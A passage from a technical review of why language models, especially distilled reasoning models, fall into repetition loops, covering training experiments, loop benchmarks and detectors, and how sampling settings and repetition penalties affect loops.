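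Vera Zúñiga also compared Pythia-410M with a version trained on the Pile with near-duplicate documents removed. The fraction fell only from 0.458 to 0.427, a difference of about three starts in 96. As he points out, this isn't a clean test. The smaller corpus had about 207 billion tokens, but training used about 300 billion, so the model saw much of the text twice. Hernandez and colleagues' results also imply that removing duplicates might have little effect if the duplicates weren't in the harmful range. And removing duplicate documents leaves the repetition within each document, which is what Li and colleagues' experiments targeted.

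He also tested whether runs end at high-inflow words, and found little sign of it once he accounted for word frequency. In 12 of the 13 models he could compare, the endpoint was in the top tenth for inflow, but common words tend to have high inflow. When he compared each endpoint with the 50 tokens closest to it in frequency, only one stood out, and the median ranked at the 32nd percentile. This supports Li and colleagues' view that inflow matters little in itself. He reports the same conclusion for Spanish, Korean and Japanese. The Spanish and Korean endpoints, at the 6th and 16th percentiles, fit that conclusion, but the Japanese endpoint, at the 96th, is evidence against it.

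The comparison has other serious limits. It comes from an unreplicated preprint by one author, who acknowledges that no one has established how the fixed-point fraction relates to repetition in generated text. The fixed points also often disappear in longer contexts.

A companion paper, *Prompt-Model Interaction Reaches the Fixed Points* (2026), found that nine tokens placed before the starting pair could move the fraction across most of its range. Instruction tuning raised one model's score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, by 60.5 points but didn't change its type of endpoint pattern.

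### Training experiments and model comparisons

Li and colleagues found that preventing a model from using repeated words during training, a method called repetition dropout, can greatly reduce repetition in its output. They tested GPT-2 models on particular collections of text, with short outputs and greedy decoding. They didn't vary the type of network, so they can't conclude that differences in the data explain why one family of models loops more than another.

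Some of their other results suggest that the network matters too. Meta's OPT models were all trained on the same corpus, yet repetition fell sharply as size increased to 6.7 billion parameters, and only slowly beyond that. The 66-billion-parameter model still repeated itself often.

They also fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on two datasets. Before fine-tuning, 47.8% of the two-token runs in its output were repeats. Fine-tuning on Alpaca, a set of instructions and responses with little repetition, lowered the share to 15.1%, while fine-tuning on more repetitive Wikipedia text arranged as instructions raised it to 54.1%. This fits their account, but the two datasets differ in other ways. For example, Alpaca's responses are usually short, and a model that learns to stop sooner has less room to repeat itself.

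Vera Zúñiga's comparison is weaker evidence about causes, because he didn't control how the models were trained. Pythia and GPT-Neo differ in tokenizer, training schedule, data order and design details, any of which could explain the gap. A difference in how the tokenizers handle line breaks might matter especially, since so many runs end there. The comparison does show that two models of similar size trained on the same corpus can have different fixed points.

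This is consistent with the training experiments, because repetitive text could increase looping in every network even if some networks learn to copy more strongly than others or are worse at learning when not to copy. Learning errors may also help explain why some reasoning models loop more than the larger models whose output they were trained on.

Researchers could measure how much the text and the network each contribute by training several network designs on versions of one corpus that differ only in how much repetition their documents contain. They would keep the tokenizer and training schedule the same and count loops in text that the models generate normally. If the text mattered most, changing the corpus would change the loop rate by a similar amount in every design, and the rates would differ little between designs. If the designs responded very differently to the same change, neither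 the text nor the network could explain looping alone.

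## Why do reasoning models loop?

Reasoning models spend much of their chain of thought going back over earlier steps. They learn to do this from training traces that contain restatements, checks and fresh starts, but some models then never stop. Pipis and colleagues trace these loops to errors in what a model has learned, especially where the next useful step is hard to find. Duan and colleagues also think loops begin at dead ends in the reasoning, but they emphasize the role of attention more, which they think keeps the model in the loop.

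### Students loop more than their teachers

Pipis and colleagues tested nine open reasoning models on the 60 problems of the 2024 and 2025 AIME, a difficult American high-school mathematics contest. They collected 20 responses per problem at each of six temperatures, with no repetition penalty. Eight of the nine models were made by distillation, in which a "student" model trains on text from another, usually larger, "teacher" model.

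| Model | Teacher | Looping responses, greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | DeepSeek-R1 | 76% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | DeepSeek-R1 | 49% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | DeepSeek-R1 | 37% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | DeepSeek-R1 | 54% |
| OpenThinker3-1.5B | QwQ-32B | 30% |
| OpenThinker3-7B | QwQ-32B | 10% |
| QwQ-32B | none | 4% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | OpenAI o3-mini | 43% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | OpenAI o3-mini | 45% |

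A student model that learned its teacher's probabilities exactly would loop as often as the teacher. OpenThinker3-1.5B loops about seven times as often as its teacher, QwQ-32B, so the teacher's text can't fully explain the looping. Some of it comes from errors in learning, which were more common in smaller models.

Harder problems also produced more loops, except in the two Phi-4 models. Pipis and colleagues ranked the 15 problems of each exam by how often a model solved them at temperature 0.8, then compared the five hardest with the five easiest under greedy decoding. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 51% of its responses to the hard problems and 13% of those to the easy ones. The Phi-4 models looped more on the easy problems, where they often found the answer and then repeated sentences such as "We'll produce answer in plain text" until they ran out of tokens.

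The ordinary instruction-following versions of Phi-4 and of some Qwen models barely loop. Pipis and colleagues suggest this is because their training text contains less backtracking and restating. Phi-4-reasoning-plus had some reinforcement learning on top of distillation, but this made almost no difference to how much it looped.

### An easy step back and a hard step forward

Pipis and colleagues first attribute looping to how the student divides probability among possible next steps. Suppose that at some point the teacher restates a known fact with probability p and takes the correct next step with probability 1 − p. Restating is easy to learn because it looks much the same in every problem, but the correct step varies, and the student can't tell which of n candidate steps this problem needs.

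If each candidate is correct equally often, the student's average loss is

−p log q_0 − ((1 − p)/n) Σ_i log q_i,

where q_0 is the probability it gives to restating and q_i the probability it gives to candidate i. The loss is lowest when q_0 = p and every q_i = (1 − p)/n. With p = 0.3 and n = 5, restating keeps its 0.30 and each candidate gets 0.14. The teacher would move forward 70% of the time, and under greedy decoding always. The student, also under greedy decoding, always restates. At this value of p, three indistinguishable candidates are enough to produce the reversal.

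Pipis and colleagues call this risk aversion, though the student hedges because training rewards it, not because it prefers safety. This hedging also helps explain why models repeat themselves when uncertain, a fallback that Ivgi and others describe. Uncertainty divides the probability of moving on among several options but leaves the probability of repeating undivided.

To see whether a transformer behaves this way, they trained one with 85 million parameters on a puzzle. A start node leads to a hub, and five arms of four nodes each lead out from the hub, with the goal at the end of one arm. The model reads a shuffled list of the connections, along with the start and the goal, and then writes a walk. In the training walks, each step goes towards the goal with probability 0.7 and jumps back to the start with probability 0.3. The hub is the only node with more than one way forward. To choose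 correctly there, the model has to work out which arm contains the goal before it writes the first node of that arm. Gregor Bachmann and Vaishnavh Nagarajan had previously found that transformers trained to predict the next token fail to learn this.

Under greedy decoding, the model mostly went from the start to the hub and back. It reached the goal in 5.5% of puzzles, compared with the 20% expected from picking an arm at random. When the arms had only two nodes, it learned to choose the right arm and didn't loop. Smaller networks looped even on these short arms. A two-layer network returned from the hub to the start about 10 times per puzzle, and a one-layer network did so 53 times. This fits the finding that small reasoning models loop more.

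Random sampling gets the model out of the loop but doesn't correct what it has learned. In a version where the training walks sometimes went down a wrong arm, the model at temperature 1 reached the goal 72% of the time, but its walks averaged 67 steps, compared with the 25 a perfect learner would have averaged.

Real traces show signs of the same thing. Pipis and colleagues took OpenThinker3-1.5B's attempt at the problem about twelve letters in six pairs, cut it off just before the final loop, and had both student and teacher continue it. The student looped in all five greedy continuations and the teacher in none. They then sampled 50 continuations from each model at temperature 0.7, and GPT-5 judged that 34 of the teacher's and 1 of the student's contained a useful insight. This shows that the student gave little probability to moving forward, but not how that probability was divided, which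 is what the proposition is about. In prose, a "step" spans many tokens and can be worded in countless ways, and nobody has a good way to add up its probability.

### Making the same mistake again

A model can also loop when no step is hard. In a second version of the puzzle, each training walk took a random arm every time it reached the hub and returned to the start only from the end of a wrong arm. The correct probability for every arm was 0.2, so the model did not have to work out which arm to take.

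The model came close to this, with errors of around 0.05. But the errors persisted within a walk, so an arm that was slightly ahead on one visit to the hub was usually ahead on the next. Under greedy decoding, the model entered its favorite arm about 12 times per puzzle on average and reached the goal in only 44% of puzzles. At every temperature above zero that they tried, it succeeded about 99% of the time. At temperature 1 its walks were also no longer than they should be, at 29.6 nodes compared with 29.9 for the teacher. (Finding the goal takes five random tries on average, at six nodes per try.)

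Part of this persistence could come from self-reinforcement, since the model sees which arm it took last time. Pipis and colleagues think self-reinforcement doesn't explain all of it. The top choice was the same on 80% of consecutive visits, but the second choice was also the same on 60%, even though greedy decoding doesn't take the second choice. This evidence isn't conclusive, because an arm in second place could have been in first place, and so been taken, earlier in the same walk.

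A small change to the training walks removed the loops. It lowered the probability of each visited arm by 0.1 and split that amount equally among the unvisited arms. After one visit, the ideal probabilities are 0.1 for the visited arm and 0.225 for each of the others, so errors of 0.05 are too small to make the visited arm more likely than the others. The model trained on these walks solved every puzzle under greedy decoding without entering any arm twice.

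The two mechanisms can combine. In a harder puzzle with ten arms, the teacher chose the correct arm half the time and gave each of four wrong arms a probability of 0.125. A student that can't tell the arms apart can still recognize the one it has just come back from. It correctly gives that arm 0.125 and spreads the remaining 0.875 over the other nine, which get 0.097 each, so a single failure makes an arm the most likely choice. The trained model looped heavily on this puzzle, entering one arm about 17 times on average, but Pipis and colleagues offer the calculation only as a possible reason.

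A real example is a problem about eight-digit numbers divisible by 22. The student model, OpenThinker3-1.5B, left the last digit out of a sum, reached a contradiction, started again, and then made the same mistake about five more times. When its teacher, QwQ-32B, took over at the first contradiction, it corrected the error in all five greedy continuations. The student eventually got past this point by making a different mistake, and ended up repeating "7 + 6 + 4 = 17, 7 + 5 + 5 = no" indefinitely. When the teacher took over there, it looped in all five continuations. The teacher almost never gets into this state by itself, but it couldn't get out under greedy decoding once the student's repetition filled the context.

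### A few looping examples are enough

Neither mechanism makes a loop harder to leave as it goes on. In the first puzzle, the probability of jumping back to the start stayed near 0.3 or drifted down, no matter how often the model had already jumped back. In both real traces from OpenThinker3-1.5B, however, the probability of the most likely token rose towards 1 after the final loop began, as expected from self-reinforcement.

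Pipis and colleagues reproduced this rise by replacing 0.1% of the training walks with walks that only went back and forth between the start and the hub. The model behaved almost normally at first, but after several returns, the probability of another climbed towards 1. In one version of the puzzle, at temperature 0.2, the average number of returns rose from 6 to 34 and the success rate fell from 20% to 10%.

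Only one walk in a thousand is a looping walk, but a few cycles in the context are enough to make a looping walk the likely explanation. An ordinary walk goes from the start to the hub and straight back with probability 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, while a looping walk always does. Each such cycle therefore multiplies the odds that this is a looping walk by about 4.8. The odds start at 1 to 999, rise to about 5 to 2 in favor after five cycles, and pass 50 to 1 after seven. A model that had learned the training data perfectly would then predict another cycle, even though it generated the earlier ones itself.

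The same calculation would predict a similar effect in the second puzzle, but there looping walks had to make up 1% of the data to increase looping even slightly. Real networks evidently learn rare patterns less efficiently than the calculation assumes. Pipis and colleagues suggest that pretraining text contains a few heavily repeated passages that could increase looping in language models in the same way.

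(A padding error affected the puzzle experiments in the paper's first version. These figures come from the retrained models, and the tests on real reasoning models never had the problem.)

### Digits and dead ends

Duan and colleagues built LoopBench to cause loops more reliably than contest problems do. It contains 700 tasks that GPT-5 wrote to their specifications. Three of its seven task types are long calculations (square roots, long division, and roots by Newton's method), often to hundreds of decimal places. The other four are the Tower of Hanoi, truth-teller puzzles, route planning, and puzzles about what a group of logicians can deduce. Every prompt includes an instruction to write out every step.

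An output counted as a numerical loop when a repeating string of digits was longer than 500 tokens, and as a statement loop when a block of sentences repeated more than a set number of times. The table gives loop rates for some of the 32 models. The open models ran at temperature 0.6 with a mild repetition penalty, and the commercial ones at their default settings.

| Model | Numerical loops | Statement loops | Total |
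|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 17.1% | 44.9% | 62.0% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 19.1% | 37.1% | 56.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 14.0% | 36.0% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 18.9% | 10.4% | 29.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 22.0% | 5.4% | 27.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 26.4% | 4.3% | 30.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 24.8% | 0.6% | 25.3% |
| R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 9.1% | 6.3% | 15.4% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 11.0% | 1.3% | 12.3% |
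| Gemini 2.5 Pro, thinking | 5.0% | 0.3% | 5.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.1, thinking | 4.4% | 0.3% | 4.7% |

Numerical loops occur in every kind of model, including those with no special training in reasoning, while statement loops occur mostly in reasoning models. Even the best commercial models of 2025 sometimes looped, nearly always on digits.

Some numerical loops begin as correct answers. The decimal expansion of 1/193 repeats every 192 digits, so a model asked for 250 places is right to copy its own earlier digits and goes wrong when it continues past the 250th place. One sample task asks for the square root of 99,980,001 to 700 places. The root is exactly 9,999, so the correct answer ends in 700 zeros, which would count as a loop for a model that treats each digit as a token.

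Statement loops usually follow an impasse. Duan and colleagues describe a model that can't find a solution but keeps trying instead of stopping. In one of their cases, Qwen3-32B was given a puzzle about twelve people who each call the others liars or truth-tellers. The model found two consistent answers, one with five truth-tellers and one with four, and these are the puzzle's only solutions. But it then reasoned that such puzzles have a single answer, wrote "I must have made a mistake", looked for another approach, and repeated that paragraph until the end of its output.

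At least one LoopBench task has no solution. It asks for a route from (0, 0, 0, 0) to (9, 9, 9, 9) that changes one coordinate by one at each move and avoids every point in between whose coordinates add up to a multiple of 3. Each move changes the sum by one, so every route must pass through a blocked point where the sum is 3. The filters that Duan and colleagues describe check decimal precision and depth of reasoning, but not whether a task can be solved. In Pipis and colleagues' terms, the only step forward on such a task is to say that it is impossible, and a model trained almost entirely on solvable problems may give that step very little probability.

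### Do larger models loop less?

Pipis and colleagues conclude that more capable models loop less and that distilled students loop more than their teachers. Duan and colleagues report no significant correlation between looping and either model size or distillation, and argue that looping comes from how models generate text rather than from limited capacity. However, Duan and colleagues' own figures are closer to Pipis and colleagues' view than their conclusion suggests.

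In the distilled Qwen models, the total falls with size in the table above and at the two other temperatures tested. At temperature 0.1 the rates were 92%, 76% and 67% for the 7-, 14- and 32-billion-parameter models, and at temperature 1 they were 19%, 15% and 14%. In the Qwen3 family the total hardly changes, because larger models produce fewer statement loops but more numerical ones. AIME problems rarely call for hundreds of digits, so Pipis and colleagues would have seen mainly the decline in statement loops. It is unclear why numerical loops increase with size. Larger models might be more likely to carry out a 500-digit calculation that smaller ones abandon.

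Duan and colleagues point to R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a distilled model that loops less than most, but Pipis and colleagues' claim compares a distilled student with its own teacher. The closest match to a teacher in the LoopBench results is DeepSeek-Reasoner, which looped on 12% of tasks. All five DeepSeek students looped more often, the four older ones on 41% to 62% of tasks and the newer one on 15%. This is only a rough check, because DeepSeek-Reasoner ran at different settings and may not be the version that wrote the students' training text.

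Decoding settings and definitions of a loop account for larger differences in reported loop rates than model size does. For the 7-billion-parameter distilled Qwen model, Pipis and colleagues report loops in 49% of AIME responses, while Duan and colleagues report 17% on the 2025 AIME at temperature 0.1 and 7% at temperature 0.6. Duan and colleagues used a repetition penalty of 1.1 and a different test for loops. They tested only 30 AIME problems, so one loop changes the rate by more than three percentage points, and the results are too coarse to support conclusions about model size.

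The claim about size therefore seems sound for loops of argument within one family of models. For loops of digits, the evidence so far suggests the opposite in one family and shows no clear pattern in the others.

### Inside a looping model

Duan and colleagues examined two models closely, the 14-billion-parameter distilled Qwen and Qwen3-8B. When a loop began, the entropy of the next-token probabilities dropped almost to zero. They also compared the network's internal states at a token that recurred in each cycle, such as a "But" that opens a paragraph. These states became more alike with each cycle until they were nearly identical. Simple classifiers using these states could tell looping from normal text with more than 99% accuracy. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the text is already visibly repeating by then.

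Just before the loop, most of the sentences that the model repeated in different words expressed doubt, such as "maybe I misread the problem" or "none of these work". Words like "But", "Wait" and "Alternatively" became unusually frequent, and the model attended to them more than in 50 comparable outputs that never looped. Duan and colleagues conclude that this attention drives the model into the loop. The measurements also fit a simpler explanation, in which an impasse produces both the hesitant words and the loop. Researchers could test whether the attention causes loops by blocking attention to those words and seeing whether loops become rarer.

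One proposed explanation for why loops persist is a V-shaped attention pattern, in which most attention goes to the first few tokens, which act as attention sinks, and to the latest 128 or so. Once those recent tokens are all repetition, the model attends to little else. *LoopGuard* (2026) describes a similar effect in long outputs, where attention in selected heads narrows to a short repeated stretch at the end of the text.

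A preference for recent text and an induction head would look alike here. In a 40-token cycle, for example, an induction head copies the token 39 places back, well inside the recent window. Duan and colleagues mention induction heads only in reviewing earlier work, and they neither sort heads by what they attend to nor ablate any. Pipis and colleagues don't examine heads at all. Neither paper shows whether the copying heads that sustain loops in GPT-2 or Pythia also do so in reasoning models, or whether any suppression heads counteract the loops.

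The puzzle can be used to estimate how much suppression would be needed to stop the model from going back. When the model first reaches the hub, going back has a probability of 0.30 and each arm 0.14, a lead of about 0.8 logits. The strongest suppression heads in a small Pythia model removed 1.1 logits from a name, which would be enough to make greedy decoding try an arm. Once the probability of going back has reached 0.99, the lead is more than 6 logits, well beyond what those heads removed. A suppression head would also have to detect the step back. In prose, such a step often opens with a word like "So" or "Wait" and then changes the wording, but GPT-2 Small's main suppression head doesn't suppress many of the function words and has no known effect on paraphrases.

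### Seeing a loop coming

If the network's state changes before the wording repeats, software could watch for the change. Duan and colleagues do this for statement loops. They average the last layer's states over each sentence i to get a vector h_i, and a linear classifier turns it into a score,

x_i = w · h_i + b,

which is positive when the sentence looks like part of a loop. A single high score means little, so they add the scores up with a method called CUSUM, short for cumulative sum:

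S_i = max(0, S_{i−1} + x_i − r).

Here r is the average score in normal reasoning. Ordinary sentences move the sum up and down by small amounts, and it never falls below zero. If r is −1, each sentence that scores +1 adds 2, so a run of them makes the sum climb quickly. The detector raises an alarm when the sum stays above a threshold for three to five sentences in a row, depending on the model.

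Across eight models, the detector caught 64% to 76% of statement loops before the text began to repeat. These warnings came an average of 37 to 51 sentences early, or roughly 1,300 to 1,900 tokens. The detector also raised false alarms on 24% to 34% of outputs that never looped. Without the consecutive-sentence rule, it caught more loops, but the false alarm rate rose to between 40% and 62%.

Those false alarms would be a problem in ordinary use. About half the outputs in the test sets looped. If only 5% did, the detector for the 7-billion-parameter model would catch 37 of the 50 loops in a thousand outputs and raise 228 false alarms, so about one alarm in seven would be correct. The false-alarm rate is also hard to reconcile with the threshold, which was set to at least 1.2 times the highest sum observed in normal outputs. New outputs of the same kind should rarely exceed that. Either the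 test outputs differed from the calibration outputs, or "highest sum" means something else.

Hesitation may also be a sign of errors in general. *Know When to Stop* (2026) cites work by Zhou and others in which the word "alternatively" was more than four times as common in incorrect traces from Nvidia's Nemotron models as in correct ones. A detector that responds to signs of doubt would then flag many traces that are going wrong but not looping.

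To interrupt loops, Duan and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Conclude now and provide the answer" into the model's reasoning. When they inserted it after a sentence had repeated three times, the 7-billion-parameter model finished its reasoning within 4,000 tokens in 80% of cases. Inserting it at the early warning instead raised this to 88%, and most other models gained between two and four percentage points. These figures include cases where the model finished with a wrong answer.

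### Reports on newer models

Some developers now publish loop rates for their own models. Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking* reports how often a reasoning model released in January 2026 fell into "doom loops" on a set of representative prompts after each stage of training. The rate was 15.7% after the stage that follows pretraining and 15.0% after training on worked examples. It fell to 4.3% and then 0.4% over two further stages, in which the company penalized loops.

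This model has 1.2 billion parameters, fewer than any that Pipis and colleagues tested. Liquid AI used different prompts and reported its own figures, so the rates aren't comparable with theirs, but a small reasoning model evidently doesn't have to loop often. Liquid AI even recommends running it with a light repetition penalty at a temperature of 0.1, where other small reasoning models loop most. Looping is still a problem in later models, though. Liquid AI's *Reducing Doom Loops with Final Token Preference Optimization*, from July 2026, still describes small reasoning models as more prone to loops, especially on hard problems and in long traces. According to gmagazine, an early version of the company's 2.6-billion-parameter model looped on 10.2% of hard mathematics and coding prompts.

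Anthropic devotes two sections of its system card for Claude Opus 4.6 to a milder failure, which it calls "answer thrashing". *Answer Thrashing*, a digest of the company's later system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives an example in which the model kept writing "81.0 mW" although its reasoning had arrived at 405 or 810. In most cases the model recovers and completes the task, so this isn't a repetition loop. It resembles the student that kept returning to the same wrong sum, except that here the model's reasoning was right.

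## What do sampling settings and penalties do to a loop?

Most software for running language models lets users adjust how it chooses a token from the logits. Unlike scaling down induction heads during generation, these settings act after the network has computed its logits, so they can affect the copying heads only by changing the text. If a penalty makes the model write a different word, the induction heads have a different token to match at the next step. But the earlier copies remain in the context, so the heads can resume the loop if the model returns to the repeated sentence.

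### Temperature, top-p and min-p

Raising the temperature shrinks the log-odds between tokens but doesn't change which token ranks first. In the toy model's established ten-token loop, a temperature of 1.5 lowers the copied token's log-odds from 4.67 to 3.11, so a sampler leaves the loop after about 23 tokens on average instead of 108.

Reasoning models loop most at low temperatures. Ginart, Kodali and colleagues (2025) report in *Lempel-Ziv Penalty* that the usual recommendation for open reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ is a temperature of at least 0.5 to 0.7, and that the Qwen team also recommends top-p sampling with p = 0.95 and top-k sampling with k = 40.

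A high temperature also flattens predictions where only one token is right. In *Turning Up the Heat*, Nguyen, Baker and colleagues (2024) measured the effect on Mistral 7B using GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. With temperature as the only sampling setting, the model solved 30% of the problems at 0.7, 18% at 1, and none at 1.5.

Top-p and min-p limit this damage by dropping unlikely tokens before sampling. Min-p, which Nguyen and colleagues introduced, keeps a token v only if

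p(v) ≥ p_base · p_max,

where p_max is the probability of the most likely token. They recommend a p_base between 0.05 and 0.1. If the top token has a probability of 60% and p_base is 0.1, min-p drops every token below 6%.

However, the unlikely tokens are the ones that would end a loop. At temperature 1, the toy model's copied token exceeds a probability of 0.95 when the 200-token context contains seven matches. Top-p with p = 0.95 then keeps only that token, so sampling becomes greedy decoding and never leaves the loop. Min-p with a p_base of 0.05 does the same from that point if a single rival holds all the remaining probability. Raising the temperature to 1.5 before applying top-p doesn't help once the loop fills the context, because the copied token still has a probability of 0.957. Holtzman and colleagues nevertheless saw very few loops with top-p at 0.95, presumably because sampling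 usually breaks out of a repeat before so many copies accumulate.

Researchers disagree about whether min-p improves the quality and diversity of text, though this dispute does not concern loops. Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025), in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, reanalysed Nguyen and colleagues' human ratings and found a significant advantage for min-p in only one of 12 comparisons after correcting for the number of tests.

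### Top-p in natural and prompted loops

Mahaut and Franzon tested whether top-p sampling has different effects on loops a model falls into by itself and loops a prompt induces. They varied p and the number of cycles already in the prompt, then recorded how many outputs contained a repetition and how closely the repeated text matched the loop from greedy decoding. They measured this match with ROUGE-L, which compares texts by their longest common subsequence and scores identical texts as 1.

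With few cycles in the prompt and p below 0.5, nearly all outputs still contained repetition, for both prompted and natural loops, but the repeated text often differed from the greedy version. ROUGE-L fell below 0.5 for prompted loops and below 0.25 for natural ones. With more cycles, prompted loops stayed close to the greedy version even at high p, while natural loops still varied in content.

In one example, greedy decoding produced the same repeated line, an advertisement for a *Mortal Kombat* download, in both conditions. The prompted model also wrote that line at p = 0.2, 0.6 and 1. In the natural condition, the model repeated a line about a different film at 0.2 and didn't repeat itself at 1.

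Top-p sampling always picks the top token when that token's probability exceeds p, just as greedy decoding would. With a low p, the output can therefore differ from greedy decoding only where the model is very uncertain, perhaps at the start of a sentence. A different token there could lead to a different sentence, which the model then repeats. This would explain why top-p often changed what the model repeated without stopping the repetition, though Mahaut and Franzon didn't check where the outputs diverged. Their test also overstates how long the loops lasted, because it counted any output with even one repetition.

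### Presence and frequency penalties

Presence and frequency penalties subtract from the logits of tokens that the model has already used. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the form in OpenAI's programming interfaces as

z'_v = z_v − α · count(v) − β · used(v),

where z_v is the logit of token v, count(v) is how often the model has generated it, and used(v) is 1 if it has done so at all and 0 otherwise. The frequency penalty is α and the presence penalty is β.

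The table applies each penalty to the toy model with a 200-token context. It gives the copied token's log-odds against a single rival that holds all the remaining probability and has not appeared before. Greedy decoding leaves the loop when the log-odds are negative.

| Earlier copies | No penalty | Presence penalty of 2 | Frequency penalty of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.47 | −2.47 | −0.97 |
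| 3 | 1.43 | −0.57 | −0.07 |
| 4 | 2.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 2.47 | 0.47 | −0.03 |
| 10 | 3.74 | 1.74 | −1.26 |
| Ten-token loop fills the context (20) | 4.67 | 2.67 | −5.33 |

The presence penalty can stop a loop with up to three earlier copies, but not a longer one. The frequency penalty is also slightly too weak at four copies, but it keeps growing while the strength of copying levels off. The log-odds never exceed 4.67 in this loop, so ten occurrences are always enough to end it, even under greedy decoding.

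In real text, the repeated token is harder to displace. If the best alternative holds only a fifth of the remaining probability, the penalty has to exceed 6.28 logits, which takes 13 occurrences. If the alternative is a common token such as "the", it is penalised too, and when both tokens have occurred equally often, the penalty doesn't change which ranks higher.

The frequency penalty also keeps growing in text that isn't looping. A token that makes up 3% of a 10,000-token chain of thought occurs 300 times, so a penalty of 0.1 per occurrence lowers its logit by 30. Ginart and colleagues found that frequency penalties failed badly on reasoning models, even at low values, and suspect this build-up is why. With a penalty of 0.3 and greedy decoding, QwQ-32B repeated one token on a competition mathematics problem until the penalty on that token grew too large, then started repeating another.

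### The multiplicative repetition penalty

The setting that most software calls "repetition penalty" divides the logit of every token already generated by a number θ, instead of subtracting from it. Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) introduced it in *CTRL*, along with a 1.63-billion-parameter model from Salesforce, and recommended a θ of about 1.2. They wanted to avoid loops while keeping greedy decoding, because sampling causes errors in factual answers. A model that ranks Canberra first as the capital of Australia may still write "Melbourne" if it samples.

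Dividing a negative logit by θ moves it towards zero and makes the token more likely, which is the opposite of the intended effect. Since 2019, Hugging Face's Transformers library has used a corrected rule, which other programs also apply:

z' = z/θ if z ≥ 0, and z' = z·θ if z < 0.

Hollows (2026), in *Gauge dependence and structured-output corruption in sign-branched repetition penalties*, points out that adding the same constant to every logit changes this rule's effect, although it doesn't change the model's probabilities before the penalty. At θ = 1.3, a token with a logit of 25 loses 5.8. If every logit were 20 lower, that token would have a logit of 5 and lose only 1.2.

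Hollows ran five models twice with greedy decoding, adding 5 to every logit in one run and subtracting 5 in the other. Without a penalty, the two runs matched at all 40,000 positions tested in each model. With a repetition penalty of θ = 1.3, between 58% and 96% of the tokens differed. Much of this difference arose because the texts diverged early, so the percentages don't measure independent errors. A presence penalty of 1 produced no differences between the runs.

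The same setting can therefore be mild in one model and extreme in another. The median logit of the top token was about 25 in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and −161 in GPT-2. At those values, θ = 1.3 lowers that logit by about 6 in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and 48 in GPT-2.

Suppose the toy model's copied token has a logit of 25 and its rival has not appeared in the text. A θ of 1.1 subtracts 2.3 logits from the copied token, enough to stop greedy decoding from continuing a loop with up to four earlier copies. A θ of 1.3 subtracts more than the loop's maximum of 4.67, so it would end a loop of any length.

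### Penalties on repeated sequences

Text can reuse a word many times without looping, so some methods look for repeated sequences instead. The bluntest is a ban on repeated n-grams, which blocks any token that would complete an n-gram already in the text. With n = 3, if "New York City" is three tokens, the model could write the name only once.

DRY, short for "Don't Repeat Yourself", uses a graduated penalty. For each candidate token, it looks for the longest run of tokens at the end of the text that occurred earlier and was followed by that candidate. If the run has n tokens and n is at least the allowed length L, DRY subtracts

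λ · β^(n − L)

from the candidate's logit. The defaults in text-generation-webui's *DRY*, the code that added the method to a program for running models, are β = 1.75 and L = 2. The default λ is zero, which leaves DRY switched off.

With λ = 1, DRY subtracts 5.4 logits for a five-token match, more than the toy loop's maximum of 4.67, and 88 for a ten-token match. It therefore acts before a long sentence has completed its first repeat, when copying is still weak. DRY finds the token an induction head would copy and lowers that token's logit, so it works like an anti-induction head outside the network.

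*Don't Repeat Yourself* (Weidmann, Roush and colleagues, 2026) compared DRY with other methods on three models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. Its main measure was the share of generated tokens that continued a match of at least four or eight tokens with an earlier sequence.

| Method | Match of 4 or more | Match of 8 or more | Average loop-free length, in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.4% | 6.9% | 100 |
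| Presence penalty | 11.2% | 6.4% | 99 |
| Frequency penalty | 9.7% | 5.6% | 135 |
| Multiplicative penalty | 8.3% | 4.7% | 137 |
| DRY | 6.5% | 1.3% | 107 |
| Ban on repeated n-grams | 4.3% | 0% | 102 |

A control that changed logits as often as DRY but ignored matches with earlier text had almost no effect, which is good evidence that the matching matters. But the main measure counts almost exactly what DRY penalizes, and DRY's inventor is one of the researchers. The multiplicative and frequency penalties did better than DRY on loop-free length.

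DRY doesn't extend matches across certain tokens, called sequence breakers, which by default include line breaks, colons and quotation marks. This keeps the penalty from disrupting formatting, but it can also let a loop continue. If a model keeps repeating a four-token line, no match can grow beyond four tokens, so with λ = 1 the penalty never exceeds 3.1 logits. An established loop in the toy model would continue despite a penalty of that size.

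### The Lempel-Ziv penalty

Ginart and colleagues base their penalty on Lempel-Ziv compression, which shortens a file by replacing repeated sequences with references to earlier copies. The penalty, or LZ penalty, favours tokens that would make the recent text harder to compress. It adds αΔ to each logit, where Δ is

- log₂|A| for a token that doesn't appear in the recent window, with |A| the size of the vocabulary;
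- log₂ δ for a token that appears δ places back but doesn't extend the current match;
- log₂(1 + (d − l − 1)/(l·d)) − 1 for a token that extends a match of l tokens found d places back.

They set α to 0.15, searched a window of 512 tokens, and limited matches to 32 tokens. With a vocabulary of 128,000, a new token gains 2.55 logits and a token that extends the longest possible match loses about 0.15, so the largest gap between them is 2.7 logits.

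That would end the toy loop under greedy decoding with up to five earlier copies, but not six. The LZ penalty probably works mainly by preventing loops from becoming established. Ginart and colleagues write that the penalty's strength rises quickly with match length, but at this setting their formula penalizes extending a 32-token match only about 0.15 logits more than extending a one-token match.

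With the LZ penalty, QwQ-32B and the 14-billion-parameter distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 produced effectively no loops, even under greedy decoding, and lost no accuracy. The tests used AIME mathematics problems and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. With the best multiplicative penalty, up to about 4% of outputs still looped at low temperatures. The LZ penalty slowed generation by less than 1%. Its range of useful strengths may be narrow, since 0.1 was sometimes too weak and 0.2 sometimes too strong.

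### Contrastive search

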